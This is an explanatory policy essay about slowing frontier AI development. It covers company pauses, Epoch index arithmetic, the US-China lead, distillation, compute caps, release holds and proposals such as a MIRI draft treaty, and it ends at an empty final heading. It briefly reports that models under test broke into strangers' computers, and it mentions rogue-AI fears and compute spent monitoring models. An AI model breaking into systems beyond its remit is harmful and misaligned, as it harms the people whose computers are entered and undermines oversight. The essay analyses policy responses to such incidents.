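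These releases don't prove the pauses had no effect, because a model released during a pause has usually done most of its training before it. A delay to pretraining in November could not have held up a model released that month. Its effect should appear in 2027, when the postponed model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). This stoppage was a response to high demand for a product and had nothing to do with slowing research.

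### Training, release and access

A delay in training slows progress the most, since the next model can't exist until training is finished. Even so, a six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, and what they learn may improve the large run when it starts. Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time, but not all of it.

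A company that delays a release already has the model and may still be able to use it to write code or test ideas for the next one. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. OpenAI's September pause was more serious because it stopped internal use as well as training. A long delay could also slow a company through lost revenue that would have paid for computing.

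GPT-6.1 Astra counts mainly as a delayed release. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the later model does the same job for customers, they waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended October date. OpenAI has not shown how much of the earlier model's training went into the later one, so its research could have been delayed by more or less than that.

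Restricting access to a released model slows research the least. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Security specialists outside that group had to wait, but the restriction didn't stop OpenAI from training Astra's successors.

For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars its own researchers from using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. If Anthropic finished such a model every two months, these researchers would spend almost a quarter of their time working with the previous one. The older model would still be useful, so research would slow by much less than a quarter, but the slowdown would recur with every new model.

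OpenAI's new safeguards also use resources for as long as they stay in place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, it can therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. If all these requirements together slowed OpenAI's research by 5 per cent, it would lose 11 days of progress over 220 days, as much as in the September pause, and the loss would keep growing.

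### When a slowdown becomes visible

At 15 points a year, a complete two-week halt of the whole frontier would leave the Epoch Capabilities Index only about 0.6 points below its former path. Epoch's revisions can move a score by a point or more, and by 1.9 in the case of DeepSeek-V3.2. The loss in points is:

loss = 15 × share of the pace lost × years

The pace lost is 1 in a complete halt and 0.5 when progress runs at half speed. Setting the loss equal to a given error and solving for years gives how long a slowdown must last before it exceeds that error. The last row uses half the width of the 90 per cent interval around Claude Fable 5's score.

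| Error in the index | Complete halt | Pace halved | Pace cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.5 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| 1.9 points | 6.6 weeks | 3 months | 15 months |
| 3.25 points | 11 weeks | 5 months | 26 months |

If the whole frontier slowed to half its pace, the slowdown would therefore have to last about seven weeks for its effect to exceed a one-point revision, and three to five months to clearly exceed the larger errors. These times are optimistic because the frontier score changes only when a new model sets a record, and the time between records has ranged from about three weeks to almost a year.

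A pause at one company is harder still to detect. If the company is not in the lead, the frontier can advance without it. If the leader pauses, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or by the company's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. For example, if the leader is one month ahead and stops for six weeks, the rival catches up after a month and then sets new records at the usual pace, so the frontier ends up one month behind schedule, or about 1.25 points. This assumes that the rival doesn't slow down too and wasn't relying on the leader's published work.

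Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the race between them, since a six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. But a six-week halt of the entire frontier would leave the index only about 1.7 points lower than it would have been without the halt.

### Will any company really slow down?

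Sceptics doubt that companies competing this closely will give up anything important. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will be able to confirm when it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue. The newsletter adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't regard the delay as costly. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain some or all of the rise.

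In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. He argues that by racing to build the most capable AI to set a good example, the company encourages others to race too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it enough for safety work to keep up.

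The main evidence against the sceptics is that the companies gave something up to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause hurt the company's competitive position, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They have an interest in appearing responsible, but they also withheld a finished model that customers would have paid for. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

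Anthropic had also disclosed the pretraining delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay, describing a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

The pauses after security incidents are weaker evidence of willingness to slow down than Anthropic's November delay, because the companies also had commercial reasons to act. A developer whose models break into strangers' computers may lose customers or face lawsuits, so it would need to fix the problem even if it cared only about profit. Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. But that delay is partly meant to protect the new model from theft, which also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

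It is therefore hard to defend the strong form of the sceptics' claim, that companies will never stop any important work, but the events of 2026 have not disproved the weaker form, that they won't stop for long enough to slow the frontier noticeably while rivals carry on. Altman and Brockman said it was difficult to hold back without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards. In September Altman had told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, and Amodei wants a law that would bind all the laboratories.

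Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's steps are in the right direction but fall far short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. By that standard, even a six-week delay that outsiders could verify would be only a small start.

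## A slowdown confined to the United States

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so a slowdown in the United States would immediately slow the frontier. Neither the cuts in Britain after 1973 nor Italy's ban on ChatGPT could do that. How long the effect lasted would depend mainly on Chinese laboratories, which are the closest behind. If they kept their pace, they would eventually take the lead, and the world would lose only some months of progress. If they need American models and ideas to keep improving, they would slow down too, and one country's policy would slow AI everywhere.

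### The objection that China would overtake

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as rejecting calls to slow AI because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

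Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI to slow down, but he thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, a view Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If they slowed more than that, in his view, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

The objection combines the claim that Chinese developers would choose to carry on with the claim that they could do so at the same speed. Good evidence supports the first claim, but people who study Chinese AI disagree about the second.

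### What Chinese officials and advisers have said

China's government responded within days to Amodei's September essay on pacing AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports similar views from Chinese experts. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". The article also points out that Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips for China in the same essay.

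China's research establishment responded in more detail at a Hong Kong forum on AI governance on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI published new essays on slowing AI. The South China Morning Post covered the forum the next day. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* adds that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

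The panel took the risks seriously. Its moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). In June, China's premier, Li Qiang, had spoken of growing risks of "losing control of technology" (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

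Given these statements, China would be unlikely to slow down simply because the United States had. But the speakers in Hong Kong were advisers responding to essays by company executives, and nobody had asked them how China would respond to an American law. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) gives another reason to expect China to refuse to slow down. According to Stanford's AI Index, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and a country that thinks it is about to catch up has little reason to stop. However, deciding to continue would not determine how fast China could go.

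### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead, roughly the measured lag, and both countries normally improve at the same speed. If the leader halves its pace and the follower keeps going at the normal speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and disappears after 14 months. By then the leader has made only seven months' progress, so the frontier is seven months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. The follower then takes over the frontier and advances it at the normal speed, so the delay stops growing.

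With each country's pace written as a fraction of normal, the general formulas are:

months until overtaking = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

delay in months = months until overtaking × (1 − leader's pace)

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months until overtaking | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | Full | 28 | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 months |
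| Zero | Full | 7 | 7 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Never | Grows by 6 months a year |

As with a pause at one company, a slowdown in the United States can't delay AI by more than the original American lead if China keeps its full speed. A complete halt would only make China overtake sooner. American policy therefore can't delay AI by several years unless China also slows down.

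The follower's speed matters much more. If it drops to three quarters of normal, overtaking takes twice as long and the delay doubles to 14 months. After that, the delay would keep growing by three months a year, because the new leader would be slower than the old one was before its slowdown.

The United States could also end its slowdown before China caught up. Six months at half pace would delay the frontier by three months and leave the United States four months ahead, even if China never slowed down. Johnson's objection to a moratorium applies more strongly to a long or permanent one than to a short one.

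How long the American lead would last depends on its size, which varies with the test used to measure it. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on tests with published questions but by eight to ten months on private ones (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). If American progress slowed to half its pace, a four-month lead would last eight months and a ten-month lead would last 20.

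### Drafting

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the cycling term "drafting" for what Chinese AI companies gain from following American ones. A cyclist riding close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. ChinaTalk argues that many people underestimate how much Chinese companies gain this way, and therefore also underestimate how compatible a slowdown is with keeping the American lead.

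Drafting takes several forms. A follower can copy an idea once someone else has shown that it works, which avoids the expense of testing ideas that don't. It can read published research or hire people who know it. It can buy training data and reinforcement-learning environments for less a few months after American laboratories paid a premium for them. Some drafting is illegal, such as stealing a model's weights.

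The most disputed form is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that much distillation is legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

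Distillation can save a follower a great deal of work by letting it train on a stronger model's successful answers. An American laboratory at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it relies on reinforcement learning, where most attempts fail. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

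### The estimate of six and a half months

ChinaTalk's main figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. By ChinaTalk's account, IFP starts with the leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

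These numbers imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, since sixteen-fold is four doublings. Distillation is worth 6.5 months, or two doublings, so it lets a Chinese laboratory do as well as one with four times its compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute might compete. The laboratory could try to invent better methods faster than its rivals do. Epoch doubts this would work, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and richer laboratories can pay more for talent. The laboratory could instead copy its rivals' methods. Copying is quick, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a new training run takes months, during which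 the rivals keep improving, and they can copy the laboratory's methods too.

Epoch thinks distillation helps poorer laboratories most, and that it could cut the compute needed by several times, but probably not by ten. The evidence is thin, and the savings looked enormous on one mathematics test but much smaller on a science test. Smaller student models also lose more ability. On a competition-level mathematics test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

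IFP's implied fourfold saving is consistent with Epoch's "several-fold", but both estimates rely partly on the same DeepSeek experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which does not describe his method.

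ChinaTalk's additions to the IFP estimate are hard to reconcile. It suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it. It also adds about two months to the measured American lead, because American companies often hold models internally before releasing them. But if compute alone would give a 13-month lead and the true lead is nine, drafting as a whole has closed only four months of the gap. Both additions can be right only if the United States would lead by more than 13 months without drafting, perhaps because it also has better software or more experienced researchers.

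### What drafting does to the overtaking date

If IFP is right, the 14-month example understates the American lead, because Chinese developers would be 13 months behind, rather than about seven, without American models to learn from. Distillation could help them get close to a slower leader, but they would have to overtake it through their own work. If the formula uses a 13-month lead and China otherwise continues at full speed, the United States could run at half pace for 26 months before China overtook it, and the frontier would be 13 months late.

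This assumes that China's own abilities would keep growing at the normal speed, that its share of computing would stay the same, and that models built by copying would not help it get ahead. Epoch AI thinks they would help somewhat, since a laboratory that has caught up is better placed to overtake its rivals. The likely range is therefore 14 to 26 months, depending on how much of China's progress is its own. Even the longer figure is a delay of about a year, far less than the many years that some safety researchers want.

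Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, said before Epoch's article appeared that the gap might be widening. In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). They blamed the chip controls, though one analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. By summer Tang was more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

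### The case that distillation matters less

Some engineers who train language models think distillation is much less important than people claim. In their view, a distilled dataset mainly gives a model a starting point, and most of the improvement comes later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use.

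DeepSeek has shown that a model can even do without the starting point. In early 2025 it described a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. The method was less efficient and the results somewhat rougher, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples. American laboratories already spend heavily on worked answers from mathematicians, doctors and lawyers, and China has plenty of people who could write them. On this view, Chinese companies distil because it is cheap, and would lose some money and time if they had to stop. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* similarly calls it a shortcut to useful training data, "nothing more, nothing less".

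This is a good argument that Chinese progress would continue without American models. It is less persuasive about how fast that progress would be, because a cheap shortcut is worth most to companies with little money and few chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, which they lack. The engineers who play down distillation say the real difficulty is building varied and reliable training environments, and ChinaTalk thinks these are among the things followers can buy cheaply after the leaders have paid for them.

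Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes this steady gap as a sign of regular copying, but a constant ratio of compute between the two countries would produce the same pattern.

Better evidence may come in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in autumn 2026, and Anthropic says this has so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. It expects some distillers to find ways round the new measures, and the measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic would probably not accept that cost if it thought distillation unimportant, although it also has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors.

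If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to say why, because the American rule on rented chips took effect in the same season. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but it also reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

ByteDance may provide a cleaner comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. In a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If ByteDance keeps pace with Chinese rivals that distil, distillation probably matters less than IFP estimates. But ByteDance is much richer than startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the comparison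 would still be imperfect.

### Could China speed up?

In the overtaking examples, China keeps its speed or slows down. It could also accelerate if American researchers or resources moved there, which would be the most damaging kind of leakage for the United States. Qian finds little reason to expect this. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less computing power to offer. An American slowdown would not give them more chips, though it might make American laboratories less exciting to work for.

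Electricity is a more common worry, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. But Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of that electricity, and cheap power can't make up for missing chips and memory. Qian also doubts that China has a useful advantage in data. Laboratories in both countries pretrain on much the same internet text, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese, and China's trade in specialised training data is at an early stage.

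Her argument covers the next few years. Over a longer slowdown, Chinese chipmakers would have time to improve, and Epoch AI considers the outcome much less certain beyond two or three years.

### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with proposing ways the United States might slow down. In its view, none of them had combined such a plan with estimates of how much China depends on American AI. ChinaTalk does so for two types of policy. The first restricts what companies use to build models, such as computing power or AI systems that do research. The second lets companies keep building models but makes them wait longer before releasing them.

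A limit on compute shrinks the lead less than it might seem to, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. The table is illustrative, as are the IFP figures it uses. One column assumes that drafting always recovers half of China's deficit, as IFP estimates it does now, and the other assumes that it always recovers 6.5 months.

| American compute relative to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months |
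|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3 months | None |

American laboratories could therefore give up half of their compute and still lead by three to five months. Drafting should help a follower less as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, so five months seems more plausible than three. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that such a limit would remove a sizable part of the lead but not all of it. However, a cut of three quarters might leave little or no lead, so the conclusion depends on how strict the limit is.

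If American compute were halved and then grew normally, the delay would be fixed. A cap that stopped it from growing would be more serious. If China's compute doubled every seven months, as the world's has been doing, it would close a 16-fold gap in 28 months. It would probably take longer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's output of AI computing power will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027.

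Most safety rules that Americans have proposed would slow American AI development only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates their cost at perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, losing 2 per cent of it would cause a delay of about three days.

Limits on automated research would work differently. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). Faisal's less detailed account describes the same proposal as a wait before deployment, which would slow research much less.

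The wait would slow progress in the same way as Anthropic's own 14-day rule, but by more. If a company finished such a model every two months, a 60-day wait would always keep its researchers one model behind. The effect depends on how much AI contributes to research. In April, Epoch AI judged this contribution perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

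China would benefit if its laboratories didn't also wait. But a 90-day wait is less than half of a seven-month lead, so American researchers would still be using better models than Chinese researchers. Amodei also suggests that the law could limit the compute companies use to advance AI, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers safety conditions, which would slow only the companies that didn't meet them.

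### Longer holds before release

Holding back the release of new models doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies. ChinaTalk argues that it would preserve the American lead better than limits on compute would, and might widen it, because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use.

Suppose American companies release a model two months after finishing it, and Chinese developers match it seven months after its release. The Chinese developers are then nine months behind the best model in American laboratories. Then suppose the United States requires companies to wait six more months before releasing each model.

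If Chinese developers depend entirely on released models, they will still match each one seven months after its release, which is now 15 months after Americans finished it. If they don't depend on released models at all, they will match each one nine months after it was finished, as before, but only one month after its release. American and Chinese products would then look almost equal, although American laboratories would still be nine months ahead. In either case, a hold would not let China overtake the best American systems.

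If Chinese developers didn't depend on released models, the measured lag would fall from seven months to one, and news outlets would probably report that China had caught up.

American companies could lose considerable revenue, which might slow American research after all. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose sales but doubts that all of the money would go to Chinese companies. Chinese models are cheap and often free to download. According to Kumari, they accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

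A hold does little about dangers that arise before release, such as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. It also keeps finished models in company data centres for longer, where spies could steal them. In the scenario set out in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals weights and research secrets but remains three to six months behind through 2028 for lack of compute. That scenario doesn't include an American slowdown, but it suggests that theft alone would not be enough for China to overtake the United States.

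ChinaTalk suggests combining the two types of policy. A limit on compute would slow the growth of capabilities, and a hold would reduce what China could learn in the meantime. Together, they might slow progress at the frontier while giving up less of the lead than the compute limit would alone.

### Using the lead now or saving it

Some people who fear AI's dangers oppose an early American slowdown for a different reason. They expect the greatest danger when AI systems approach or exceed human abilities in most fields. At that point the leading country may want to pause development for several months to check that it can control those systems, and it can do so only if nobody is close behind. In the earlier example, six months at half pace reduced the American lead from seven months to four. If the United States then halted completely, a rival at full speed would catch up in four months instead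 of seven.

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, through stricter chip controls and action against distillation. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* made a similar argument in 2024, warning that both sides would abandon caution in a tight race. Anthropic would benefit commercially from some of these measures, but people with no stake in the company also hold this view.

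The argument assumes that China would not respond to an American slowdown. China might slow down too, because it felt less need to hurry or had less to copy. If it instead went far ahead, it would have more room for caution than either country has now. Those who want to save the American lead reply that the lead would still shrink on balance, and that any slowing in China would come early, when it was least useful.

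The case for slowing down early is that the regulators, independent testers and secure data centres needed for safety take years to set up, and a country that waits for the dangerous moment may not recognise it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also questions Anthropic's assumption that transformative AI (systems powerful enough to remake the economy) will arrive within two years. If it takes much longer, the United States would have time to rebuild a lead that it used up by slowing down in 2027.

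Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. She put the question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation, because any gap can seem too small to someone afraid of losing. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead comes closest to an answer, but the company has not promised to slow down once it is reached. A 12-month lead would allow two years at half pace before a follower at full speed caught up.

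The United States might also recover much of the lead it gave up, because that lead rests largely on chips. If American companies slowed their research for six months but kept their 16-fold advantage in compute, they could afterwards do more experiments and larger training runs than their Chinese rivals, and the gap should widen again. Such a recovery would be less likely once AI systems do most of the research, because each improvement would speed up the next, and a rival that got ahead during those six months might stay ahead.

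## A slowdown agreed between countries

A slowdown in the United States alone would delay frontier AI by about a year at most if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. If China slowed down too, the delay could be much longer. As of early December 2026, no governments had announced an agreement to slow down together. The most modest proposal is a letter that asks only for the means to slow down, and the strictest is a draft treaty that could ban frontier training for decades.

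### How it would differ from a winter

Unlike a winter, an agreed slowdown could leave funding and demand intact, because the rules would restrict only particular activities, such as training larger models. Companies could keep selling their existing models and use the income to pay researchers. Once governments lifted the rules, training could restart within weeks, whereas interest in AI took about two decades to recover after 1987.

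The contrast is weaker for a long slowdown. Much of the money going into data centres is a bet on better models, and investors might withdraw it if governments ruled them out for ten years. Researchers would find other careers. Under a long agreement, funding could therefore fall as far as in an AI winter, even while millions of people kept using chatbots every day.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately.

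The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so all training, research and sales would continue for now. The letter also doesn't specify which countries would take part. A comment in thezvi's post suggests that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's vice-president of AI research, Dawn Song, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. A count on the day of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The total number of signatories later passed 1,300, according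 to IFP.

The letter probably attracted so many senior people because its request is so modest. Fortune (2026) calls its language "notably careful and slightly vague". Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks human survival depends on one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal, complains that the letter understates the danger. For example, it recommends "security measures", which he considers futile against machines that can improve themselves. thezvi agrees but thinks a blunter letter would have lost signatures. The signatures show that many people who build AI want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it now.

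### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His plan has three steps, each covering more of the world than the last.

| Step | Who takes part | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents |
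| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries | Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments, including China's | Coordinate as far as each side can verify what the other does |

Training and technical progress would continue under all three steps. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. The United States would struggle to gain that much time alone, so the plan probably needs its third step, which is the hardest.

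Companies have made the most progress on the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators access to everything employees can see, because they have trade secrets to protect. If American companies hesitate to show their methods to American evaluators, they will be far more reluctant to show Chinese inspectors.

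The second step could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties when he signed the July letter. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

In the third step, Amodei asks China to cooperate while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models. China's government has little reason to welcome this combination, although the chip controls might give American negotiators something to trade.

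Elon Musk endorsed the essay but predicted that research would not slow down and that companies might instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the plan would delay products without slowing frontier research.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The strictest of the three proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team. It sets out the articles of a treaty, with a commentary on each, meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

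The MIRI draft limits training by the number of operations it takes.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers submit their code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

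These limits are far below the computing power used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times the banned amount, and that even the updated DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running such models but could not legally train them again from scratch. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judged safe.

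Governments would have to find the chips to enforce the limits. The draft bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. A group of that size would need about two years to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations if it ran nonstop at its full rated speed. Real training runs are slower, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for a large run.

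Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little under four years at that rate, a legal training run would be enough to produce a model as good as GPT-5. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than a single H100, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers.

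The draft therefore restricts research as well. It would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would allow only listed techniques in monitored training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Governments would check on these people through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to stop capabilities from rising. This part of the draft would be the hardest to enforce, because inspectors can't detect an idea by its size or power use.

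The treaty is meant to cover every country, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of its council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries that stayed out would be denied AI chips and might face sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project. The restrictions would last until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems, which might take decades.

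### Talks between the United States and China

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had reached a consensus on tariffs and AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

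The next exchange was due by November and may have settled further details. At the end of that month, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the incident hotline and encouraging more cooperation. Neither step limits what anyone may train or release.

IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying that both countries follow them. That would be close to what the employees' letter asked for. Because verification methods take time to develop, preparing them now would also help if both governments later decided to slow down. So far, President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Chinese advisers have said that development comes first.

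### What would make an agreement global

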